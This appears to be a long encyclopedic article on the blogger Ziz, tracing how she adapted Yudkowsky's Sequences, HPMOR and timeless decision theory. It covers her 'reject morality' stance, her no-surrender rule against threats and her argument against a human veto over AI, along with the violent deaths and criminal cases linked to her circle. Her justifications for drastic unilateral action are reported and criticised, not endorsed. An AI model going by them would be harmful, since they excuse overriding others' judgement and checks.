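# Ziz's reading of Yudkowsky's Sequences, Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and timeless decision theory

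## Who is Ziz, and which of Yudkowsky's ideas did she start from?

Ziz LaSota, usually known as Ziz, is an American blogger who wrote about motivation, morality and strategy on the site Sinceriously. She came out of the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do, and many fear that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the movement's founding writer, and Ziz built much of her outlook from his essays known as the Sequences, his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), and his account of rational choice, called timeless decision theory. She is best known from news reports about six violent deaths between 2022 and 2025, which involved people whom the press calls Zizians.

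### From donor to protester

Ziz took a degree in computer engineering at the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013. In *Net Negative*, a long memoir post on Sinceriously, she recalled that in 2012 she began reading about threats to human survival. Her concern about these threats later brought her to California. She also began giving money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work out how to make a very powerful AI safe. She was a vegan before she became a rationalist, and her first question about such an AI was how it could benefit all sentient life, including animals. She asked Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, whether she should do research or earn money to donate. As Ziz remembered it, Salamon told her to go to graduate school, find a business partner there, drop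 out and give away what their start-up earned. Ziz went to graduate school and dropped out, but did not carry out the rest of the plan.

She also learned from Yudkowsky in person. In 2014 she missed one of his lectures, asked five people in the room whether they would like to hear it again, and took them along to ask him to repeat it. About thirty others also wanted to hear it. The lecture was on how to find start-up ideas. Yudkowsky suggested looking for some way in which the world is broken, then checking whether a known obstacle, such as regulation or network effects, explains why nobody has fixed it. If nothing does, perhaps nobody has seriously tried. When Ziz applied for start-up jobs in 2015 so that she could move to the Bay Area, she applied this test to each company's business model.

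In 2016 she attended CFAR's Workshop on AI Safety Strategy. A lecturer there remarked that most people who entered the field would probably do more harm than good, or be "net negative". Ziz took this personally and asked someone at the workshop, whom the post calls Person A, whether they expected her to be net negative. Person A said yes. She offered to submit to a panel's judgement and, if a large enough majority thought her net negative, to leave the community for good and stop trying to improve the world. Person A proposed a series of private conversations first, which the post describes as intrusive and, in places, degrading. In the end she did not leave. The post gives only one side of these events and was written years later.

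Ziz and a co-founder next started Rationalist Fleet, which aimed to let rationalists live on boats and escape Bay Area rents. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, the co-founder described the aim as freeing people from corporate jobs so that more of them could work on AI safety. The group bought an old tugboat in Alaska and sailed it to California, where they couldn't keep up with the maintenance. The co-founder shut the project down in 2019.

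Over the same period, according to the pseudonymous critic Mojave in *The Zizians*, Ziz's blog Sinceriously went from a self-improvement column with advice on motivation and habits to a place for her ethical and social theories, and grew more bitter until the latest posts accused MIRI and CFAR of sexual and financial crimes. Mojave wrote to warn people away from Ziz and is hostile throughout, but the outline fits Ziz's own account. She and her associates alleged that the two organisations discriminated against trans women (Ziz is one), that donors' money had gone to silencing a former staff member's accusations against MIRI's leaders, and that both organisations ignored animals in planning for a future shaped by AI.

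Accounts of the break differ over whether Ziz left or was pushed out, though both may be true. The Nation (2025) reports that Ziz and her friends drifted away, coming to fewer events as they found more sympathetic company online. CFAR's staff remember something closer to an expulsion. Salamon tried to keep Ziz out of a fellowship programme because of Ziz's beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting Ziz after more of its staff raised concerns.

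The quarrel became public in late 2019, when Ziz and three others went to a CFAR alumni reunion at a retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, wearing robes and masks. Her co-founder, one of the four, called the plan "peaceful but annoying". Someone driving to the reunion that day recalled in a LessWrong discussion, *my journey to the dark side*, that the protesters chained their vehicle across the entrance road while a class of fifth graders was still on the site. Venue staff called the police, who treated the scene as a possible school shooting, sent a helicopter and searched for bombs. The protesters had no guns. Mojave counts five protesters, but police arrested four, and officers had mistaken a maintenance worker for an armed fifth, so this part of the account, at least, looks second-hand. The four accused CFAR employees of making a false report and sued the county over their treatment.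 A court dismissed the suit, and in 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges.

An anonymous critic coined the name "Zizians" after the protest. The people it refers to reject it and do not regard themselves as a group with a leader. Six deaths have been linked to them. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, said several people attacked him with blades in November 2022. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder under a California rule that can hold people responsible for a death their crime provokes, and the trial is due to start in January 2027. Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on the last day of 2022. Prosecutors charged their daughter with two counts of first-degree murder in June 2026, and Ramer reported in *A member of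 the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not think she acted alone. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the earlier attack, and a 22-year-old data scientist faces a murder charge. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a German trader, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. Bauckholt's companion has pleaded not guilty to charges over Maland's death, and federal prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in September 2026. The federal charge against Ziz herself is possessing firearms and ammunition while a fugitive from justice. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge granted her lawyer's request for an evaluation of whether she is fit to stand trial.

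### Reading a blog that survives in copies

People now read Sinceriously through mirror sites and the Internet Archive, and several of the most cited captures date from 1 February 2023. A capture date shows that a text existed by then, but not when Ziz first posted it or whether she revised it before the capture, so quotations from the blog may differ from what she first wrote.

Ziz's post *Net Negative* is mostly about 2016, but she warns at the top that the memories are "old" and "frayed" and that she may have some events out of order. She also adds later thoughts in square brackets. The post is good evidence of how she saw those events when she wrote it, but weaker evidence of what she believed as they happened.

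### The Sequences and Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, several hundred short essays, mostly between 2006 and 2009. He published them first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. He begins with how to hold beliefs, arguing that a belief should affect what one expects to see, that evidence should change one's confidence in it by a definite amount, and that people reason badly in predictable ways. He then covers language, physics, consciousness and morality before reaching the worry that led him to start writing, that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care about nothing humans care about. Readers who finish the essays share a vocabulary and a strong sense that people should act on ideas. Ziz came to LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on the suffering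 of animals and other minds, so she already had an interest in suffering, which Yudkowsky had not made central.

HPMOR, which Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015, brought the same material to a much larger audience. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic knowing about experiments, probability and cognitive bias. He sets out to test how spells work and intends to abolish death. The novel is well over half a million words long, and much of it consists of arguments between Harry and Professor Quirrell, a brilliant and ruthless teacher who turns out to be the villain, Voldemort. It is also the source of "heroic responsibility", the idea that a hero is responsible for the outcome whatever others were supposed to do. Ziz knew the book well. When she told Person A that she would make no binding promise, she compared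 the promise to the vow that Voldemort forces on Harry to stop him from destroying the world.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The third idea Ziz took up is more technical. It grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set the contents of the opaque box and gone away. She put in $1,000,000 if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both.

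| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box find the million 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both boxes average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these sums, one-boxers get more on average as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

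Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Under CDT, the player should still take both boxes, because the money is already in place and nothing the player does now can move it. Let *p* be the player's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Defenders of CDT know that people who follow this advice tend to leave with $1,000. They answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that rational players do worse only through bad luck. They add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would urge the player to take both, whether it was full or empty.

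Yudkowsky thinks a decision theory is flawed if its followers predictably end up poor. He considers a predictor who forecasts the player's choice accurately by working through the player's reasoning in advance. Two calculators given 7 × 8 will both show 56 because they carry out the same calculation, even though neither affects the other. The player's choice and the predictor's forecast match for the same reason. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper, one should therefore choose as though determining the output of the abstract computation one carries out. If that computation outputs "one box", it does so in the predictor's model as well as in the player's head, so the million is very probably there.

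TDT differs from choosing whichever act would be the best news. In one thought experiment, a gene causes cancer and also makes people enjoy smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. Lighting a cigarette would be bad news because it suggests that the smoker has the gene, but quitting would not remove the gene, and the gene does not contain a copy of the smoker's reasoning. Under TDT, a person should smoke in this case and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

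Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published in 2017. Its rule is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E[ *V* | do( FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) ]

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for a map of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed, *a* for an available act and *V* for how good the outcome is. E means the expected value, "argmax" picks the act that makes it largest, and "do" means setting something by hand and following the consequences through the map. Under this rule, the agent considers each answer its decision procedure could give to the situation, supposes that the procedure gives that answer wherever anyone or anything runs it, and chooses the answer with the best expected result. CDT's rule instead uses do(*act* = *a*), which changes only the player's act and leaves the forecast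 unchanged.

FDT, the successor to TDT, also treats observations differently. Vladimir Nesov posed the standard example on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have given her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and she asks for the $100. A TDT agent takes the result into account first, so it has nothing to gain by paying. FDT evaluates a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a single act. Before the toss, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so an FDT agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails.

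Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged a gap in the theory. To apply the rule, one has to work out what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has, which is like working out what would follow if 7 × 8 were 57. Nobody has a general method for doing this or for drawing the map *G*. In Newcomb's problem, the answer follows from the stipulation that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Ordinary people guess at one another's reasoning badly and often do not try, so it is much less clear how their choices depend on one another's reasoning.

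Ziz wrote on Sinceriously, recalling the 2016 workshop, that she "didn't really believe in applications of timeless decision theory between humans", but she applied it there anyway. She had been considering suicide if the panel judged her net negative, and she saw that if the judges expected this, they might withhold an honest verdict out of pity. So she thought she might be "timelessly obligated" to be someone who would go on living. The judges are like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because they act on a forecast of what she will do afterwards.

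## What did Ziz take from the Sequences and Methods of Rationality, and what did she reject?

Ziz still shared Yudkowsky's view of what was at stake with AI long after she stopped trusting the organisations he inspired. In a comment under *Net Negative*, on Sinceriously, she wrote that she was still "orienting my life around saving the world", and that her beliefs about safe AI were very similar to what she had learned from MIRI and CFAR, which she no longer funded. Like Yudkowsky, she expected a machine far more intelligent than people to take lasting control of the future. She called it the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single power at the top of the world order. She disagreed with Yudkowsky about whose good the machine should serve and how far people can trust themselves when they try to save the world.

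### Large numbers and a stronger mind

Yudkowsky advised his readers to "shut up and multiply", meaning that they should do the arithmetic in a moral choice even when the answer felt wrong. *Circular Altruism* (2008) offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and saving 500 with a probability of 90%. The gamble saves 450 lives on average, but many people prefer the certain 400. They tend to switch when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths against a 90% chance that nobody dies.

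Ziz adopted the Sequences' method of multiplying to compare outcomes. When some people at the 2016 workshop said they felt worth only half a person, she told them that they were whole persons, and that anyone who wanted to sacrifice themselves could weigh one life against more than seven billion. She also applied the method to herself, and thought that nearly all the expected value of her life lay in the "right tail", the small chance that she would do something enormously good. She had asked Person A whether she herself would be net negative. Person A did a similar calculation and reached the opposite answer, that Ziz would most likely do slight good but her worst possible outcomes outweighed it. In an invented example, someone with a 99% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm has an expected value of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. If the rare outcome is 1,000 units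 of good instead, the expected value is +10.99. The answer depends on a guess about the rare outcome, and neither Ziz nor Person A had a way to check their guess.

Yudkowsky also encouraged readers to want a much stronger mind. *Trying to Try* (2008) starts from Yoda's line in Star Wars that there is no try, and argues that people who promise to try often aim only at having tried, so they stop short of what success would take. Ziz thought the AI safety organisations had lost this quality of "actually trying", though people there had once discussed it. She was willing to give up almost anything to have it herself. When she heard of tulpas, imagined companions that some people believe can take over the body of the person who imagines them, she was briefly excited about replacing herself with an ideal agent for good. She gave this up because it would probably take a year and she would have little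 control over the result.

In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, Ziz's Rationalist Fleet co-founder recalled her early posts as essays on inner cohesion and self-trust. They partly continued CFAR's ideals and partly responded to a habit, common among rationalists at the time, of threatening oneself into working.

### Heroic responsibility

In *Methods of Rationality*, Harry explains heroic responsibility by telling Hermione that warning a teacher about a danger does not make the teacher responsible for what happens next. Ziz applied this idea to the largest decision she could imagine.

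In 2012 she had asked herself which side to take on the future of the world. She feared that humans would spread the suffering of animals "across the stars", and she considered destroying the world to prevent this before she decided to help save it. She was not a negative utilitarian, someone who holds that only reducing suffering matters and who can therefore conclude that an empty world would be better than this one. She told one of Person A's colleagues that there was a wheel she could use to partly steer the world, and "I would not leave it unmanned". She preferred her own judgement to chance, however unqualified she was. She said her doubts disappeared as soon as she saw it this way.

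The obvious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a drastic step alone, it happens if even one of them misjudges it. Someone at the workshop told Ziz that people can be wrong about values as well as facts. If any one of 1,000 people could destroy the world, and each had an independent 1% chance of arriving at values that called for it, the chance that none of them would is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Ziz gave a reply that someone with badly mistaken values could also give. She said the curse hardly applied when nobody else had her information and values. She added that if her values really did favour destroying the world, then destroying it would be good by those values, so she had better work out what they were.

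*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that a James Bond villain also sets himself an audacious goal, ignores society's disapproval and waits for nobody's permission. Ziz had noticed something similar at the workshop, when she heard a story about Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In the story, Legg urges MIRI to drop its mathematical approach because deep learning will produce powerful AI first. He says that if MIRI won't listen, he will have to try to make deep learning safe himself, because it is the right thing to do. Ziz thought he had very likely made things worse. She also "figuratively heard my own voice" in his words, and it scared her.

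Yudkowsky put checks on heroism into the novel. Professor Quirrell persuades Harry that a prisoner in Azkaban, the wizard jail, is an innocent victim. Harry, sure that he is acting heroically, helps free one of Voldemort's most dangerous followers. Voldemort later forces Harry to take a vow with one exception, which depends on the honest agreement of a friend he has confided in. Ziz rejected even an improved version of the vow because she would not give up "my capacity to be extreme".

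She did use one of Quirrell's techniques. When Person A asked her how a hypothetical fight to the death between them would go, she forced herself into the right state of mind with a mental routine from the novel, which consists of thinking only of killing and not flinching. She answered because she thought accurate information about herself would help Person A judge her. She disliked doing it, and said it felt as if she had lost "one drop of magical blood".

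### Light-side Sith and other heroes

Ziz often explained her ideas through fiction. Her co-founder remembered long talks about Harry and Dumbledore from HPMOR, the web serial *Worm* and several video games, but above all about "light side" Sith. In Star Wars, the Jedi serve others and restrain their passions, while the Sith follow their passions and seek power. Ziz wanted the Jedi's altruism with the Sith's passion. She thought that altruism comes from the heart rather than from social pressure, and that self-restraint does not make it stronger. She also thought that power reveals and magnifies what is already in a person, which is something terrible in most Sith but would be compassion in some people.

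Many of her other role models do something terrible, or give up their own purity, for the sake of everyone else. She summed up her ideal with a scene from the cartoon *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, in which a predecessor tells the gentle young hero to kill a conqueror because his duty to the world comes before his spiritual needs. She admired a version of Lex Luthor who betrays a Superman turned tyrant. She also described herself, half joking, as looking for Frostmournes. In the game *Warcraft III*, Frostmourne is a cursed sword that a prince takes up to save his people, and he loses his soul by doing so.

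Her co-founder later judged the dark style a slight mistake that probably came from expecting people to see her badly. At the time, Ziz had a practical reason for it. She believed society could corrupt her through any reluctance to be at odds with it, so she thought it safer to see herself as a villain from the start.

### Four ants in a bathtub

Yudkowsky had toyed with the idea that animals might be people. In *Methods of Rationality*, Harry learns he can talk to snakes, starts checking his breakfast for meat and then worries about plants. But Ziz found it "scary" that Yudkowsky seemed to use "sentient" (able to feel) to mean "sapient" (able to think as humans do). Other rationalists alarmed her more. She recalled that when she compared animals to human babies, some of them accepted that it would be all right to eat the babies too, as long as they were not someone else's property.

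Ziz used the word "people" for any creature that might have feelings. She told Person A about a morning when she found four ants in the bathtub and needed a shower before work. She did not know whether ants feel anything, but she tried to do justice to "the people they might have been". Her reasoning, as she set it out on Sinceriously, went through each option:

- She could skip the shower. She presumed that smelling bad at work would make the world worse by more than four deaths, because her work bore on the fate of billions.
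- She could carry the ants out with paper and a cup, but she would probably be late, which she thought would also do more harm in the long run.
- She could turn on the water, but she expected drowning to be a worse death than crushing.

She crushed them and made herself imagine as much as she could of what it felt like. While she did this, she recited lines from *Worm* about people who commit atrocities because everyone on Earth would otherwise die.

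Mojave quotes this story to show that Ziz gives insects about the same moral worth as humans, but ends the quotation at the paper and cup, before she explains why she did not use them. The whole story supports only the weaker claim that she was ready to treat the ants as possible people and to feel their deaths, but thought a very small expected gain for the world outweighed four of their lives. Person A defended eating meat in much the same way, saying they had more energy for saving the world after giving up vegetarianism. Ziz admitted that, as far as she could put her morality into words, "it said they were right", but she did not find the argument motivating and stayed vegan.

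### Why an AI with human values looked dangerous

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, wherever those wishes agree. One safeguard he discussed was a "last judge", a person who would see a forecast of the result and could veto it. Ziz thought the veto might ruin the future, because people today may be as unfit to judge its morality as someone from 3,000 years ago would be to judge ours.

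She worried most about whose wishes the AI would start from. She told Person A's colleague that humans had made Earth a hell for far more beings than they had helped. She feared that if an AI locked in the values of people who don't care about animals, nothing could correct the mistake later.

Ziz did not trust most people to build a good future, even once they could make meat without animals and nobody gained from cruelty. A pamphlet for the 2019 protest, as Mojave reproduces it, responds to the objection that a rich future won't need farms with "Indifference is not enough." People who no longer gained from hurting animals would still gain nothing from helping them, so an AI that served those people would have no reason to stop wild animals from starving, for instance, or to stop settlers from taking wild nature to other planets.

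Person A argued that Ziz should let other people adjust her values a little in return for their caring a little about hers. She asked Person A to imagine arriving on a planet where everyone values not sentience but some arbitrary property unrelated to it. An AI that carried out this planet's wishes would wipe out every feeling creature to make room for more of the property. Person A said they would start to value the property somewhat. Ziz said that turning against parts of her own mind for such a trade would be "conspiring with a foreign power".

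Ziz's position is in tension with her own view of moral progress. Yudkowsky's AI would follow what people would want after learning and thinking more, so if animals matter, one can hope that people would come to see it. Ziz said that moral progress was "completely predictable", and that the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham had foreseen most of it, including concern for animals. She denied being a follower of Bentham, though Mojave presents her circle's morality as his utilitarianism. She meant only that anyone who was trying at all could have seen what was coming. If so, an AI that worked out where human values were heading ought to predict it too. Her fear makes sense only if most people are not trying and would not start however much they learned, which is close to what she came to believe.

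### From "reject morality" to "good"

In her post *My Journey to the Dark Side*, Ziz told readers, "Reject morality. Never do the right thing because it’s the right thing." She told them to use moral words only in quotation marks, when predicting what other people would think. In a LessWrong post with the same title, a reader of Ziz's blog described being hurt by its ideas. The reader compared Ziz's view of humanity to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's story in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children and consider it good.

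After a start-up took advantage of Ziz, a friend sent her *The Gervais Principle*, a series of essays by Venkatesh Rao that sorts the people in a company into the clueless, the losers and the sociopaths. The sociopaths see through the company's pretences and hold the power. Ziz resolved to become a sociopath in this sense because she expected that otherwise people would keep wasting her efforts and the world would end. She took this to mean giving up social empathy, though not necessarily compassion.

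After "reject morality", the next lines of the post are about keeping the feeling that first made a person care about right and wrong, and letting it "express itself some other way", though some readers took the phrase for a defence of selfishness. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view than it sounds. *The Moral Void* (2008) asks readers to suppose that the structure of the universe commanded something horrible, and suggests that they instead do what they would have wished it to command. So he too rejected an external morality that binds people regardless of what they care about. But he kept the word "right". In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), it refers to a large and fixed set of concerns, such as happiness and freedom, so a pill that made someone enjoy murder would not make murder right. Ziz saw the word as a way for a corrupt society to control people. When she disagreed with one of that society's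 rules, she looked for related rules and considered whether the reverse of each might be true.

In *Neutral and Evil* she sorted people in terms drawn partly from Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. An evil person, she wrote, is typically a neutral person who has become better at getting what they want, "more like an unfriendly AI". She advised readers who recognised themselves to aim for "lawful evil", a term from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and to stay able to cooperate with others.

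Later she reclaimed the word "good". Mojave quotes a passage in which she calls this "a turnabout", since she had once described good as a set of values outside any single person. She now thought the word fitted her own values as well as language allowed. In her view, people who ate meat and used the word for their own values were deceiving others, and she would not let them talk her into calling herself a villain again.

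In Ziz's theory, as Mojave describes it, every person has two "cores", one in each half of the brain, and each is either good or nongood for life. A nongood core has a filter that gives the person full agency only for survival or for protecting offspring. In a good core, that filter is broken. Mojave says that about 95% of people are nongood, 5% have one good core ("single good") and 0.25% have two ("double good"), and that only the double good can act fully for others' sake. These figures do not fit together. If 5% of cores are good and a person's two cores are independent, 0.25% of people should have two good cores (0.05 × 0.05), as Mojave says, but 9.5% should have exactly one (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), not 5%. Mojave cites no measurement for any of the numbers.

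Ziz also applied the theory to Yudkowsky. In 2016 she had told Person A that Harry's "dark side" in HPMOR had the same values as the rest of him. After a friend analysed the novel, she changed her mind and suggested that Harry's two sides were at odds because Yudkowsky was single good.

Her co-founder once largely shared her cynicism about people who eat meat, but gave it up after leaving her in 2022. In a small town on the other side of the country, people who ate meat kept being kind in ways that no selfish motive seemed to explain. One person's experience cannot settle how many people are good, but the theory has trouble explaining this kind of evidence.

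As Ziz became surer of her own goodness, she trusted the institutions less. In 2016 she was willing to leave the community for good if Person A and a few colleagues said she should. In later comments on Sinceriously she called MIRI and CFAR "fallen organizations" and accused Person A of having used her willingness to sacrifice herself to screen out a potential whistleblower, an accusation that remains unproven. In the long run, she wrote, one should trust people only if one trusts their aims "out to infinity". Yudkowsky's *Your Price for Joining* (2009) had warned against standards like this, arguing that people like his readers demand too much before joining a common effort and should often put up with a group's faults for the sake of what it can do.

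### Yudkowsky's rules against harmful means

Yudkowsky knew that readers might use his moral arithmetic to excuse terrible acts. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that people run on "corrupted hardware". Among our ancestors, someone who sincerely believed that he would rule better than the old chiefs could win followers, and once in power he tended to favour himself and his family. Natural selection rewarded this pattern, including the sincerity. So when a person feels sure that they should seize power for everyone's good, that feeling is poor evidence that they should. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine without this flaw might rightly kill one innocent person to save five, but he argued that a human can never be certain enough of facing such a choice.

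In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is the right thing to do, because they are far more likely to have made a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing would be right in one case out of 1,000, and that a person's judgement wrongly approves it in 2% of the rest. Over 1,000 cases they will approve about 20 wrongful killings and at most one rightful one, so about 95% of the killings they approve will be wrong. Most will be wrong whenever real exceptions are much rarer than errors of judgement. The rule would not protect against these errors if a good enough argument could override it, because the mistaken cases come with good arguments too.

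No direct reply from Ziz to either essay has come to light, and *Net Negative* mentions neither, though it deals with the same problem throughout. Her worst fear, as she described it, was that "I’d say 'the difference is that I am right' when I was wrong." To guard against this, she looked for people to judge her rather than rules to follow. She had gone to the workshop with a plan for an app that would match people to make pornography, which she hoped would in effect legalise prostitution and earn a fortune for AI safety. She was willing to sacrifice her honour and risk prison for it. She dropped the plan when Person A said that a scandal would deprive the AI safety movement of the legitimacy it needed. Years later she gave different reasons: money was not worth that much, and there were safer ways to get it. Both times she rejected the plan because of its expected results, whereas a person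 following an ethical injunction would refuse to do a forbidden thing without first working out the results.

In later comments on Sinceriously, Ziz criticised MIRI's leaders for not deciding in advance which moral lines they would die to defend, and she praised principles that a person will follow "although the universe screams you’re wrong". This brought her closer to Yudkowsky's method, since his ethical injunctions are also principles to hold against one's own arguments. But it took her further from his purpose, because his injunctions are prohibitions, which a person can always obey by doing nothing, while her principles could require drastic action.

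Ziz also disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that power would corrupt even people who meant well. She thought it revealed what they already were, so people who were good all the way through had little to fear from it. Like his evolutionary story, her theory treats selfishness as the normal human design, but it exempts the few people whose filter has broken, and she counted herself among them. As evidence, she claimed never to have deliberately done wrong. Yudkowsky's argument applies even to people who can honestly say that, because the would-be ruler in his story fully believes his own case.

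## How did Ziz turn timeless decision theory into a rule of conduct?

At the 2016 workshop Ziz doubted that timeless decision theory (TDT) had much use between humans. On her blog she came to treat it as something to live by, above all when someone makes a threat. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Before making a threat, people guess how their target will respond.
2. If they expect the target to give in, the threat pays and they make it. If they expect the target to resist, they have nothing to gain.
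3. Their guess follows the target's real way of deciding, much as the predictor's forecast does in Newcomb's problem.
4. So in deciding how to respond to threats, a person also settles which threats other people will make.
5. A person should therefore be someone who never gives in, and should act that way even after a threat has arrived and resisting costs more than yielding.

This conclusion is a no-surrender rule. Its absolute form comes from Mojave, a hostile critic, who attributes it to Ziz's circle. Mojave says they think surrender is never valid, because giving in means choosing a strategy that invites coercion, while fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. Mojave lists "nosell" and "collapse the timeline" as their phrases for this. Ziz did write about refusing blackmail whatever the stakes, and about collapsing timelines, but she also described a case in which, under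 her theory, a person should submit.

### Promises to oneself

Ziz's early post *Self-Blackmail* is about threats that people make against themselves. She once kept a file of commitments on the understanding that breaking one would permanently end the file's power, so each new commitment was backed by all the others. She used it to make herself work more. One part of her gave the orders in advance, and the other carried them out without deciding anything. After about half a year, she committed to too much in the file on too tight a deadline, and it failed. She then had to make hard decisions all the time, and thought she got better at them.

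She objected to such schemes on the grounds that the self who makes a promise knows less than the self who has to keep it. For example, she had blamed weak will for her reluctance to do what her thesis adviser wanted, when it was a sign that the adviser was bad for her. She objected for the same reason to Beeminder, a service that charges users money when they miss their goals. She wrote that people who use it are "practicing being blackmailed".

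Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who had talked about this with Ziz, partly agreed. She thought ambitious schemes of this kind were unwise but defended modest ones, such as her own habit of recording how much nicotine she used without promising to use less. She saw a stronger case for binding agreements between people, such as a contract to rent a car. For longer-term goals, she suggested looking for investments that make sense only if one follows through. For example, home gym equipment might be worth buying for someone who really expects to exercise twice a week, but not for someone who doubts it.

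Ziz objected to binding her future self, but she also wanted to refuse threats at any cost. TDT and FDT make these two positions compatible. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim that an FDT agent doesn't need binding promises, because it always acts as it would have bound itself to act. The agent's later self sees the reason for refusing a threat and chooses to refuse without being bound. Ziz had treated her own offer to leave the community the same way. She recalled on Sinceriously that she made it "as a confident prediction not a promise".

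### Guns, bears and an election

Sinceriously's *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* is about making a principle hold under pressure. A person with a gun who sees a grizzly bear charging will fire the gun, not swing it as a club, because they really believe that guns propel bullets. Ziz wanted people to believe in decision theory in the same way. Someone who refuses blackmail out of pride, or because refusing suits the story they tell about themselves, is following what she called narrative breadcrumbs, and will stop following them when the danger is close. She thought that trust in one's own reasoning could serve in place of intuition. For example, a person who is told that the car key is in the box whose number is 13 × 5 goes to box 65 without any effort of will.

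Her test case is an election in which you hold the deciding vote and one candidate is more likely than the other to start a nuclear war. The safer candidate pays people to study you, concludes that you would never vote for the riskier one, and therefore helps the riskier one win the other party's primary. The chance of war is 10% if the riskier candidate becomes president and 1% otherwise. The riskier candidate is certain to win if you vote for them, and still has a 25% chance if you vote for the safer one.

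Ziz said she would vote for the riskier candidate because the safer one's scheme was "game-theoretic blackmail". She put the risk of war at 2.5% if she gave in, but this leaves out the chance of war under the safer candidate. The right figure is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 1% = 3.25%, still far below the 10% risk under the riskier candidate. The person she was talking to asked how she could put avoiding blackmail above preventing nuclear war. She answered that refusing is itself a way to prevent war. If the safer candidate had expected her to vote like this, the riskier one would not have won the primary and the risk would have been 1%. To act on this at the polling station, she wrote, "You must actually believe integrity collapses timelines". A timeline here is a course of events, and a person collapses it by being someone nobody would have started it against.

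Refusing lowers the risk only if the candidate can predict well enough who would refuse. Let *m* be the chance that the candidate tries the scheme on a voter who would refuse, and suppose the candidate always tries it on voters who would give in. Voters who refuse then face an average risk of 1% + 9% × *m*, and voters who give in face 3.25%, so refusing is better if *m* is below 25%. Ziz gave no estimate of *m*, though in her own story, the campaign hired the best people it could find and still mispredicted what she would do. If she was mistaken, billions of other people would share the risk.

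She accepted that someone who did not believe that integrity prevents such schemes would vote for the safer candidate. So her refusal depended on a factual belief about how other people predict and respond. This belief is much harder to check than a belief about guns, because everyone has seen what guns do, at least on film. When a reputation for refusing deters a blackmailer, the person who was spared may never know. Ziz wrote that with some principles there may be no demonstration "until it's too late", but she hoped that people could come to trust them anyway.

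The post ends with the case that calls for submission. A ruler plans to set a bear on a captive. He wants a chase, so he releases anyone he thinks would stand still, and he reads people correctly 99% of the time. The captive says they will stand still, but the ruler does not believe it and opens the cage. Running now gives a 25% chance of escape. The post leaves the choice to the reader, but a later comment, written as the author, confirms that TDT favours standing still. Captives who would stand still survive 99% of the time, because the ruler lets them go. Captives who would run survive 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 25.75% of the time. The theory favours the response that would prevent the harm if others expected it, and sometimes that response is to give up.

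In the comment Ziz regretted the example, because it obscured what she thought other rationalists had missed. She wrote on Sinceriously that the version of TDT Anna Salamon taught at the workshop was "strictly about preserving timelines (via submission)". People who take one box in Newcomb's problem, for instance, behave so that they get a good offer. Ziz thought her own version was unusual because it also covered refusals that make a bad course of events disappear, but Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail case that uses the same idea. In it, an FDT agent who already holds the blackmailer's letter considers refusing by imagining "a world in which she was never blackmailed". The idea fits FDT, which focuses on policies, more naturally than it fits TDT.

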